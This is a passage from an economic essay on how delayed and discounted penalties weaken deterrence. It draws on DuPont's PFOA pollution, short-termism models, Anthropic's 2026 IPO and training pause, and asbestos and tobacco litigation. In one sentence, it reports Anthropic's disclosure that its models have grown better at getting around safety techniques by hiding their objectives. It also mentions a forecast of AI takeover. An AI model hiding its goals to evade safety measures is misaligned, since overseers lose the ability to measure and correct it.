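| Rate of 9.8%, but all $1.14 billion due in 1985 | 1,042 | 15.2 | 1.5% |

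The 13.5% rate comes from the article's appendix and is arguably better suited to payments this far away, since 9.8% is the rate on a three-month loan. The higher rate makes polluting look even more profitable. But at 4%, a company facing the same choice would need to be confident that its chance of being made to pay was below about 6% for polluting to look profitable. The result therefore depends heavily on the year DuPont made its choice.

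The last row changes only the date of the penalties. They are the same size as before and still compensate people who were never DuPont's customers, but the break-even probability falls from 16% to 1.5%. Although DuPont's case also involves an externality, on these figures the delay alone made the penalties about a tenth as effective.

Another reason to think 19% is too low is that Shapira and Zingales compare the incinerator with all of the penalties, as if installing it would have prevented every later lawsuit. But Schmid wrote that the officials in 1984 defined liability as only what DuPont would add "from this point on", because it was already liable for 32 years of emissions. If the incinerator would have avoided only half of the penalties, the published break-even probability doubles to about 38%.

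Bills since 2017 have a small effect in the other direction. Chemours (2025), the company that took over DuPont's Teflon business, announced a settlement with New Jersey in which it and DuPont's other successors will pay $875 million over 25 years for pollution with PFOA and related chemicals. If they pay in equal instalments, the payments would have been worth only about $7 million in 1984.

### How likely did punishment look?

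Nobody knows what probability, if any, DuPont's managers had in mind. Schmid called the basis for a decision "subjective", and the documents contain no calculation like the one above. Shapira and Zingales argue that the perceived chance was probably below 19%, for two reasons.

Regulators rarely found out about dangerous chemicals. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that reported risks they had previously kept to themselves. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. DuPont itself had been using PFOA for more than three decades without a penalty.

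The other reason is that DuPont's opponents needed a lot of luck:

- The Tennants, whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found a lawyer through a family connection. Robert Bilott normally defended chemical companies, so he knew how to search their files, and his firm paid him a salary through almost twenty years of litigation.
- DuPont's lawyers had not realised that courts could demand personal messages sent from work accounts. Some very frank emails survived as a result.
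- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to allow people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Most American states still do not allow this.
- Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 took part, which gave an independent science panel enough data to link PFOA to six diseases.

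If each of these had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 6.25%.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because it gives the probability of only one route to punishment, and almost any detailed chain of events looks improbable afterwards. DuPont's incentives depended on the chance that anybody would succeed by any route. If there had been four independent routes, each with a 6.25% chance, the probability that at least one would work would have been about 23%, which is above the threshold. An insider at 3M did report concerns about PFOA to the regulator, and Bilott learned that the chemical existed from 3M's announcement that it would phase it out. Another lawyer might have discovered it the same way.

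In *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?*, an earlier summary from 2017, Shapira and Zingales cited 3M as a company that had escaped heavy liability. Within a year, 3M had settled its own pollution claims for $850 million, according to Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pollute*. But the plaintiffs relied largely on evidence from the lawsuits against DuPont, so the settlement is not an independent example of a polluter being caught.

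The assumption of perfect foresight about the amount is also unrealistic, though it is meant to make the argument harder to prove. When DuPont spun off Chemours in 2015, it put its maximum liability for the 3,500 injury claims at $128 million, according to Claims Journal's *DuPont, Chemours Reach Agreement Over ‘Forever Chemicals’* (2021). DuPont settled the claims 19 months later for $671 million. Wall Street had overestimated the amount by $300 million, according to an analyst quoted in *DuPont Settles Lawsuits Over Leak Of Chemical Used To Make Teflon* (Nair, 2017), and DuPont's shares rose 1% on news of the settlement.

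The evidence that executives expected a very large penalty in 1984 is weaker than the article suggests. Shapira and Zingales rely on a description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue", but they date it to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. If the executives expected a smaller penalty than DuPont eventually paid, the break-even probability was higher than 19% and the incinerator looked even less attractive.

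DuPont gave Chicago Booth a different explanation, saying it had acted on a good-faith belief that low levels of C8 were not a health hazard. If the executives did believe this, they would have expected few successful lawsuits at any time, and discounting would have had little effect on their choice. Schmid's memo partly supports DuPont, because it records a consensus that low levels were not a hazard.

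But DuPont later seemed unwilling to find out the truth. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales say the documents contain no clear proof of a conscious decision to harm people. Their conclusion that polluting was probably the profitable choice can be right even if nobody at DuPont chose it for that reason.

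It is also only one case, and the authors knew how it ended when they chose it. They picked DuPont because it was a rich, respected company with a reputation for long-term thinking, and so one of the least likely to behave this way. We can learn from it how deterrence can fail, but not how often it does. Companies that install the incinerator in time rarely appear in the literature on corporate scandals, and neither do polluters that are never caught, because their internal documents stay private.

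### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation all failed

Shapira and Zingales argue that regulation, lawsuits and reputation all failed in DuPont's case because all three depended on information that only DuPont and 3M had. People who expect companies to behave well usually rely on these safeguards to back each other up. If a regulator is too close to the industry, victims can still sue, and if the courts are slow, the company should at least lose its good name.

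Lawsuits came too late. It took about 17 years from the 1984 meeting for residents to bring their class action over the drinking water, another 11 for the science panel to finish linking PFOA to disease, and 5 more for DuPont to settle the injury claims. These correspond roughly to the delays in detection, attribution and payment described earlier. DuPont lengthened all three. A company lawyer ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down, the executives declined to fund research, and once residents had sued, the company filed motion after motion. In the formula, then, $t$ is partly under the company's control. At a 12% discount rate, every extra year of delay cuts the present value of a penalty by about 11%. (Charging interest on damages for the years before judgment, one of the authors' proposals, would reduce this reward for stalling.)

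Regulators had little evidence to act on. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals already in use as safe unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. For PFOA, most of that evidence was in DuPont's files. The law required companies to report substantial risks, but DuPont used several names for the chemical in its reports, which made it harder for officials to connect them. After the company found PFOA in water above its own safety guideline of one part per billion, a team it had appointed jointly with West Virginia's environmental regulator raised the acceptable level to 150 parts per billion. The state official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy the company hired to carry it out.

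The people who made the decision faced only a weak threat to their reputations. Shapira and Zingales looked up the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984. By 2003, when the national press began to cover PFOA seriously, 19 had died or retired, and the coverage did not link the other ten to the pollution. It also did not mention the business executives from the 1984 discussions. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability when they chose him.

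A company outlasts its managers' careers, so its reputation should in principle still be at risk decades later. The break-even calculation leaves this out by setting reputational losses to zero. If DuPont had expected to lose as much from a damaged reputation as from legal penalties, the threshold would have halved to about 9%. Shapira and Zingales think the likely loss was small. They point to research showing that companies face much smaller market penalties for harming outsiders than for cheating people they do business with, and note that DuPont could refer awkward questions to Chemours after the spin-off. The first reason concerns who is harmed, so it would apply even without a delay.

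They conclude that reputation generally deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, but does little against those that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. DuPont's treatment of its own staff fits this. When 3M's rat study raised the possibility of birth defects in 1981, DuPont promptly moved women of childbearing age out of jobs that exposed them to PFOA. By the 1984 meeting, it had an exposure limit for workers but none for the public. A birth defect is visible within months, and an employee whose baby had one would know to suspect her work. A neighbour who developed kidney cancer in 1995 had probably never heard of PFOA. Employees also had a direct relationship with DuPont, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time from the effect of being an outsider. But it does show that the company could act quickly on incomplete evidence when the people at risk worked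 for it.

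## Quarterly results and the horizons of managers and investors

The DuPont arithmetic doesn't depend on managers being impatient, but impatience can make a company neglect much nearer penalties as well. Suppose a seller of medical AI could avoid a $1 billion penalty by spending $10 million on a study today, and would otherwise have a 5% chance of paying it. At a 12% discount rate, the expected penalty is worth about $36 million today if it is due in three years, but only $1.7 million if it is due in thirty. A patient company would therefore fund the study if the penalty were three years away, but not if it were thirty.

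A short-termist company might not buy the study in either case, perhaps because its chief executive plans to leave in two years or wants this year's profit to look good before a share sale. By turning down a $10 million study worth $36 million, the company makes its shareholders poorer. More patient managers would correct that mistake but would still ignore the thirty-year penalty.

### Why managers inflate earnings that investors see through

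*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers who care about the share price can have a reason to cut useful spending to raise this year's profit, even if they never fool investors. The economist Michael Jensen had argued in 1986 that such managers have no reason to be short-sighted, because investors should realise that later profits will suffer, and the share price should fall.

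In Stein's model, part of a company's earnings will last and part is temporary luck, but investors see only the total. When earnings rise, they sensibly raise their forecasts a little. Managers can add to this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, which means skipping worthwhile spending that outsiders can't observe. They skip the least valuable projects first, so each extra dollar borrowed costs more than the last. They stop when

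$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\,\alpha_0}{r}\right)$$

where $b$ is the amount borrowed, $c'(b)$ is what the last borrowed dollar will cost next year, and $r$ is the yearly return that shareholders require. The share of their stock that managers sell at the market price each year is $\pi$, and $\alpha_0$ is how much investors raise their forecast of future yearly earnings when current earnings rise by a dollar.

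Suppose $r$ is 10%, $\pi$ is 0.1 and $\alpha_0$ is 0.2. An extra dollar of earnings makes investors expect another 20 cents every year from then on, which adds $2 to the value of the company's shares. Managers will then give up as much as $1.47 next year to gain a dollar now. If they sold no shares, they would give up at most $1.10, which is best for the company. So these managers would cancel a safety test that cost $1 and saved $1.40 the following year.

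Investors know this, so they subtract the expected borrowing from reported earnings and arrive at the right share price on average. But if a manager stopped borrowing, reported earnings would fall short of expectations and investors would conclude that the business had got worse. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Shareholders would be better off if managers never inflated earnings and investors never expected them to, but any manager could then gain by inflating earnings.

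This can happen even if managers don't sell shares. A takeover threat has a similar effect because a buyer could force them to give up their shares at the current price. So does a need to raise money by issuing new shares, and AI companies need a great deal of money.

The cuts fall on spending that investors can't see. Investors can easily identify a new factory, but extra attention to clients, Stein's example, looks like any other operating cost. Staff time spent looking for slow harms is probably closer to the client work. It is counted within research or wage costs, and outsiders have little idea how much of it a company should do.

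### What finance executives admit

Some cuts don't show up in company accounts, so Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked managers about them in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. They emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, and 267 answered. Another 134 filled in a paper version at a conference in New York in November 2003.

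Of these executives, 78% would give up some of the company's economic value in exchange for smoother earnings. They were also willing to make small or moderate sacrifices to meet analysts' forecasts. According to the January 2005 draft of *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, most would avoid starting a profitable project if it meant missing the current quarter's consensus forecast. In a press release from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, one of the researchers recalls being surprised that executives preferred these real sacrifices to adjusting the accounts. The stigma of accounting fraud after Enron's collapse may explain this preference.

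Most of the executives thought they were making the right choice. Investors believe that nearly any company can "find the money" to hit its target, so they take a miss of even a cent or two as a sign of hidden problems. Stein described a similar trap.

About nine in ten eligible executives did not answer the survey, and those who did may have repeated what they learned in business school. Graham and his co-authors also point out that people don't always act on their beliefs. The questions were about financial reporting, so the answers don't show how much safety work companies cancel. But if executives would postpone a project that makes money for their own shareholders, they probably wouldn't protect a safety study that mainly benefits strangers.

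### Investors who wait for distant profits

The main reply is that investors do pay for profits they expect far in the future. Jensen pointed to start-ups such as the biotechnology company Genentech, which had high share prices while investing heavily and losing money. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, and Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, have since defended stock markets with similar arguments. Kaplan adds that critics have complained about short-termism for decades, and that if they were right, American corporate profits should have suffered by now.

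Investors don't even have to be patient themselves. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that someone who holds a share for a week can still profit from a factory that will take years to pay off, because the next buyer will pay more for the share once the plan is known. (The same paper warns that share prices also move for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects, and that this can make capital more expensive.)

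AI companies fit the reply very well. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). By 30 November its market value was $1.42 trillion (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등*). That is about 21 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The table gives its results in billions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*; Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

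| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 144% | 1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Investors who value such a company at $1.42 trillion must be counting on profits many years away.

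Stein argued that start-ups' current earnings reveal very little about their future, so $\alpha_0$ is close to zero and managers gain little by inflating those earnings. A money manager told him the analysts' joke: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic may be reaching that point. In early November, some investors were reportedly considering a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). Falling technology shares and more expensive financing contributed to the drop, so one disappointing quarter doesn't explain all of it.

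### Distant profits and distant harms

Even investors who look ten years ahead and make no mistakes count only the money that the company will receive or pay, and discounting affects both in the same way. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of earning the company $1 billion in 2036, and also does $1 billion of damage to other people that year, for which the company has a 5% chance of having to pay. At a 12% discount rate, the profit adds $193 million to the company's value today and the damage subtracts $16 million.

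Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds this imbalance in the company's share prospectus. The risk section takes up about 30% of the document and treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic. Overreliance on AI gets one passing mention, and deskilling, where people lose abilities because they let a machine do the work, gets none. Chakravorti helped compile a rival register of AI harms, which includes the case of a Polish doctor whose skills declined in this way. He has an interest in promoting the register, but deskilling is a good example of a harm that could build up for years while Anthropic's customers keep paying.

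He also suggests that costs borne by outsiders could eventually reach shareholders, but the 5% in the example would have to rise a lot before it affected the share price much.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic is a useful test because it describes itself as safety-focused and recently had to list its risks publicly. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the company's 335-page prospectus of October 2026. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI, which now helps with its research, could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

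According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline. (It warns too that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.)

A week later Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which requires AI to help fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It had not concluded that any existing model met the definition.

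Anthropic warns in its final prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company is already under price pressure, with price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reducing its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

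These warnings are weaker evidence about Anthropic's behaviour than they might seem. A company selling shares has to disclose its risks, and investors may sue if it leaves one out. So we would expect long lists of dangers from careless companies as well as careful ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the document is, if anything, too reassuring. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he argues that the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business.

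There are some signs of near-term commercial pressure. In September, shortly before it filed the prospectus, Anthropic promoted new models by saying that its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. OpenAI, launching a model around the same time, warned customers that its safeguards might block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes Anthropic's tone as commercially friendly. But interrupting fewer harmless requests is an improvement, and we can't tell from the 85% figure whether more harmful requests got through.

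### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's legal structure is meant to stop shareholders from pushing it towards quick profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three main protections:

- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".
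- A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can generally choose and remove a majority of the board.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The share carries no right to profits.

The founders' share removes one of the pressures in Stein's model, because no outsider can win control by buying ordinary shares. Anthropic's need for new money is also modest for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and about $70 billion of its spending commitments fall due in the following year. But its commitments total $895 billion, so it may well need investors' goodwill again.

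But keeping hostile shareholders away doesn't increase the present value of a penalty in 2056. Of the three protections, the public-benefit duty is the most relevant to slow harms because it requires directors to consider injuries that the company may never have to pay for, though it lets them decide how much weight to give those injuries. Anthropic tells investors that its public-benefit duties may conflict with its financial performance.

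Critics doubt that the structure will work when it matters. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will run the company more or less indefinitely and can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He adds that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with no special focus on AI safety. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* questions whether formal commitments would affect decisions if the leadership wanted something else. If these critics are right, how much weight Anthropic gives the long term depends mostly on what its seven founders want, so long-term interests could be protected very well or not at all.

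The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks good intentions aren't enough. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the moral concerns of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cannot be reconciled with his self-interest, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Ten weeks after Karpf wrote this in September, Amodei announced a different kind of delay.

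### The six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the decision.

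Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

This is evidence that a company will accept a cost before anything has gone wrong. It also counts against Mowshowitz's prediction a month earlier that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. According to Fudan University, Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

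It is less clear how much the delay slows Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and expects the 14-day wait to matter more. If Anthropic kept to that wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

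A delay that slows capabilities so little may not cost much money either. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $780 million in sales, but releasing it three days late would cost only about $56 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because the forecasters were estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive, not when sales would. Reassigning more than 100 people who build models could be a larger sacrifice than the delay.

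Some benefits of safety work also come quickly. Stolen model weights would hurt Anthropic at once, because a thief could use or sell its most valuable product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, says a reputation for responsibility helps it hire. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those employers almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, a company can benefit immediately from preventing a distant harm. But recruits have to be able to see the practice, so a quiet study of long-term effects would help hiring less than a public pause.

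Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day the delay was announced, but the delay doesn't explain the whole rise. Alphabet rose 7.4% the same day, and some buyers were probably looking for a bargain after Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. The news also wasn't entirely new, because the final prospectus had already mentioned what was apparently the same delay, a pause in training of more than a month to guard against theft.

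Even a share price rise caused entirely by the delay wouldn't prove that Anthropic does enough for safety. Jensen concluded that managers weren't underinvesting to please the market, because share prices tended to rise when companies announced new projects. Stein answered that short-sighted managers approve only unusually profitable projects, so their announcements should be especially good news. Similarly, a company that took only the safety measures investors liked would see its shares rise each time.

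### If AI changes everything within a few years

Some people in the industry expect enormous changes very soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. A company that believed anything like this might reasonably disregard the lawsuits it could face in 2040.

Expecting radical change shortens a company's horizon for latent harms, such as a child's stunted skills, much as the risk of closing would. Suppose managers think each year brings a 20% chance of a change so large that old liabilities no longer matter. Combined with a 12% discount rate, this gives an effective rate of 40% a year. A $1 billion penalty due in ten years is then worth about $35 million today, roughly what a penalty of the same size due in thirty years would be worth at 12% alone.

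Anthropic's spending commitments suggest that it expects to be in business after 2030. Only about half of the $895 billion falls due by the end of that year, although some of the commitments are conditional or can still be cancelled. A company could still expect to keep its profits after a transformation but escape penalties, for instance if the technology changes faster than the law.

Short timelines could give a company a stronger reason to prevent a sudden catastrophe, even as they weaken its reason to study slow injuries. A disaster that may happen next year is well within any company's planning horizon, and discounting barely reduces its cost. A company that expects vast profits in the 2030s also has more to lose by destroying itself first.

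Competition may cancel much of that stronger reason for caution. Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could damage its business, even if its own models were not involved. Its own caution therefore removes only part of the danger, while it bears all the losses from falling behind. The faster AI improves, the greater those losses are. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI because Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals.

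## Asbestos and tobacco

Asbestos and tobacco companies sold harmful products for decades before they paid much for the damage. Executives in both industries had good evidence of the danger long before then. Their decisions show how companies can behave when they know about a harm but expect to pay for it much later, if at all.

### Asbestos: damage that nobody could see

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, roofing, pipes and brake linings. Handling it releases dust. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) reports that up to half of the fibres a person inhales lodge in the lungs. The tissue around them slowly scars, which makes breathing difficult. This disease, asbestosis, can progress for decades after a worker's last exposure. Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest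 or abdomen.

Calhoun and Hiller put the latency of asbestosis at 10 to 30 years and that of mesothelioma at 20 to 40. Later studies suggest longer delays, perhaps because more time has passed since people breathed in the dust. Among 1,353 Dutch patients in *Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma*, the median latency was 49 years and the longest 78. *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* gives a shorter average of about 34 years for mesothelioma in South Korea.

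Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation installer, began working with asbestos in 1936. In 1964 a doctor examining him for an insurance policy noticed that his lungs looked cloudy on an X-ray and suspected his job was the cause. Doctors diagnosed asbestosis in January 1969 and mesothelioma a year later. Borel sued eleven manufacturers but died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld damages of $79,436 for the manufacturers' failure to warn him. The ruling came 37 years after his first exposure, and for the first 28 of those years nobody had noticed anything seriously wrong.

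Manufacturers had known about the danger for most of that time. The Fifth Circuit found that by the mid-1930s experts universally accepted that asbestos dust was hazardous. In 1935 Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, wrote to the president of the second-largest: "Our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity." The following year the two men proposed a joint research programme, and the laboratory that carried it out agreed to let the companies decide whether to publish the results. Multinational Monitor (1987) reports that Johns-Manville settled eleven workers' compensation claims out of court during the 1930s. Borel and his colleagues, meanwhile, told each other that the dust dissolved in their lungs.

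Insurers noticed the danger even earlier. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, American and Canadian companies began refusing to insure asbestos workers shortly after 1918. This protected the insurers but did not make asbestos more expensive to sell. Johns-Manville's liability insurers did not refuse to renew its policies until 1976, when they said they could no longer estimate what it would owe.

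Some asbestos research was misleading because it was done too soon after workers were first exposed. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in US Navy shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes longer than that to show. Twenty years later Irving Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 insulation workers around New York. Almost half had signs of asbestosis, as did more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience.

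### Johns-Manville's bankruptcy

The *Borel* ruling started a rush of lawsuits. Johns-Manville received 159 new suits in 1976 and 792 in 1978. In 1977 a victims' lawyer discovered the letters from the 1930s, which undermined the company's claim that it had lacked sufficient evidence of the danger until 1964. By 1981 the company was spending an average of $23,400 per claim on its defence and $16,000 on the award.

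In August 1982 the asbestos manufacturer Manville filed for bankruptcy, even though it was still profitable and had $2.3 billion in assets. The filing froze every claim against it. In December 1986 the court accepted a plan under which a trust for victims would take over at least half of the company's shares and pay out an estimated $2.5–3 billion. The plan diluted the value of existing shareholders' stock by 94%.

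In *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), the research organisation RAND counted at least 73 asbestos-related bankruptcies by mid-2004, 36 of them since 2000. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had made claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Claimants received 42% of that after both sides had paid their lawyers and other costs.

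### Tobacco: 48 years from evidence to settlement

Machines made cigarettes cheap in the 1880s. Lung cancer, until then very rare, became common after a delay of roughly 25 years, according to *This is not a pipe*. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains that doctors suspected better diagnosis or car exhaust was behind the increase. In 1912, Isaac Adler suggested a connection with smoking. Two German-language studies in 1939 and 1943 found that most lung cancer patients smoked, but few English-speaking scientists cited them until much later.

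The evidence became much harder to ignore in 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking habits of people with and without lung cancer in Britain and found a strong association. *Maintaining momentum* calls this a landmark study. An American study published the same year reached a similar conclusion.

The industry responded by funding its own research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John W. Hill, head of a public relations company, convinced tobacco executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which funded sceptics and amplified disagreement among scientists. The companies did not have to prove that cigarettes were safe, because smokers had a reason to keep smoking, and juries to hesitate, as long as the question seemed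 open.

The first smoker's lawsuit also came in 1954. *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) describes how the companies defeated two waves of suits, in the 1950s and the 1980s, by making each case as expensive as possible and never offering to settle. They also argued that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk. An opinion on the Norwegian government's website quotes a description of this defence as a "storm cloud" over every smoker's claim. The defence was hard to reconcile with the companies' public position that the risk was unproven.

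The companies changed course only when state governments sued in the mid-1990s to recover what they had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, note that until the companies settled with the states, they had never paid an individual smoker's claim. They had not lost any of the state cases either, but on 23 November 1998 they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. Its main terms were:

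- The companies would pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years and continue paying indefinitely. (Four other states had already settled for $36.8 billion.)
- Each year's payment would depend on current cigarette sales. Together with the four earlier settlements, this worked like a tax of about 40 cents a pack.
- The companies would stop targeting young people, using cartoons in advertisements, advertising outdoors and paying for cigarettes to appear in films.
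- The industry's two main trade associations would close, including the research body that had grown out of the 1954 committee.

The agreement gave the companies no protection from smokers' own lawsuits, and juries later awarded some smokers very large sums.

The table compares Borel's case with the history of American cigarettes. One column covers a single person and the other a whole population, so only the pattern is comparable.

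| Part of the feedback delay | Asbestos: Clarence Borel | Tobacco: American smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment to harm | Begins work in 1936; scarring starts at an unknown date | Mass production in the 1880s; lung cancer rises about 25 years later |
| Harm to detection | Cloudy X-ray in 1964 | Adler notices more lung tumours by 1912 |
| Detection to attribution | Diagnosis of asbestosis in 1969 | Strong studies in 1950 |
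| Attribution to payment | Appeals court upholds damages in 1973 | Settlement with 46 states in 1998 |

Borel waited less than five years between his diagnosis and the ruling. Most of his delay was biological, although the manufacturers' secrecy meant that he didn't know to leave the job. With tobacco, the last stage took 48 years, in large part because of the companies' legal tactics.

### Why the two industries ended differently

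Asbestos causes signature diseases, meaning diseases that can be traced to a single cause. RAND describes asbestos as the only known cause of mesothelioma, and asbestosis is by definition caused by asbestos. A victim of either disease could be confident that asbestos was responsible, but not which manufacturer had supplied it. The Fifth Circuit accepted that nobody could determine which exposure had made Borel ill, but still upheld a judgment that made the six remaining defendants jointly liable.

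Most of the diseases that smoking causes also occur in people who have never smoked. Suppose an exposure multiplies the rate of a disease by $R$. The share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without it is then

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

If $R$ is 1.5, the exposure caused one in three cases among exposed people. Each patient can say that it might have caused their disease, but will struggle to show that it probably did. For mesothelioma, $R$ is so high that the exposure caused nearly all such cases.

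This explains less about tobacco than it first appears to. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* mentions a roughly fifteen-fold rise in lung cancer among British men in the early twentieth century. If smoking caused the whole rise, it was responsible for 14 cases in every 15. Smokers with lung cancer therefore had reasonably good statistical evidence that smoking had caused their disease, but they still lost in court. The argument that they had chosen to smoke probably hurt them more. Borel had also known that the dust was bad for him, but not that it could kill him, and the court held that a worker has a right to decide whether to take such a risk. The states had a further advantage over smokers because the argument about choosing to smoke did not apply to them.

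The tobacco companies survived because their settlement tied the payments to future sales. Johns-Manville, by contrast, owed money for products it had sold decades earlier. It could not charge more for those products after the fact, and if it raised its current prices, builders could buy from a company with no old debts. Viscusi and Hersch explain that states had to pass laws charging new cigarette makers a similar amount per pack, even though those firms had done nothing wrong, so that nobody could undercut the companies that had settled.

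Smokers therefore paid most of the cost of the settlements. Estimates cited by Viscusi and Hersch suggest that a 10% increase in cigarette prices reduces sales by only 4–7%. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement (the MSA)* reports that the major companies raised prices by more than $1.10 a pack between 1998 and 2000, while the settlements cost them 40 cents a pack. Philip Morris had 49% of the American market in both 1998 and 2005.

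The states also acquired a reason to keep the companies in business. By 2005 they had raised about $16 billion by selling bonds backed by future settlement payments. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion in a separate case, the value of the bonds fell by 20%, because investors feared that the company would miss its next payment. (The state's supreme court later overturned the award.)

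Tobacco companies can still seek creditor protection when a court orders them to pay directly for past harm. In March 2019 a Quebec appeals court upheld damages of C$13.5 billion, and according to *Perspective on Cancer Control* the companies promptly obtained creditor protection, which put the award on hold. This suggests the design of the American settlement mattered at least as much as the nature of the product.

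### Whether liability changed the original conduct

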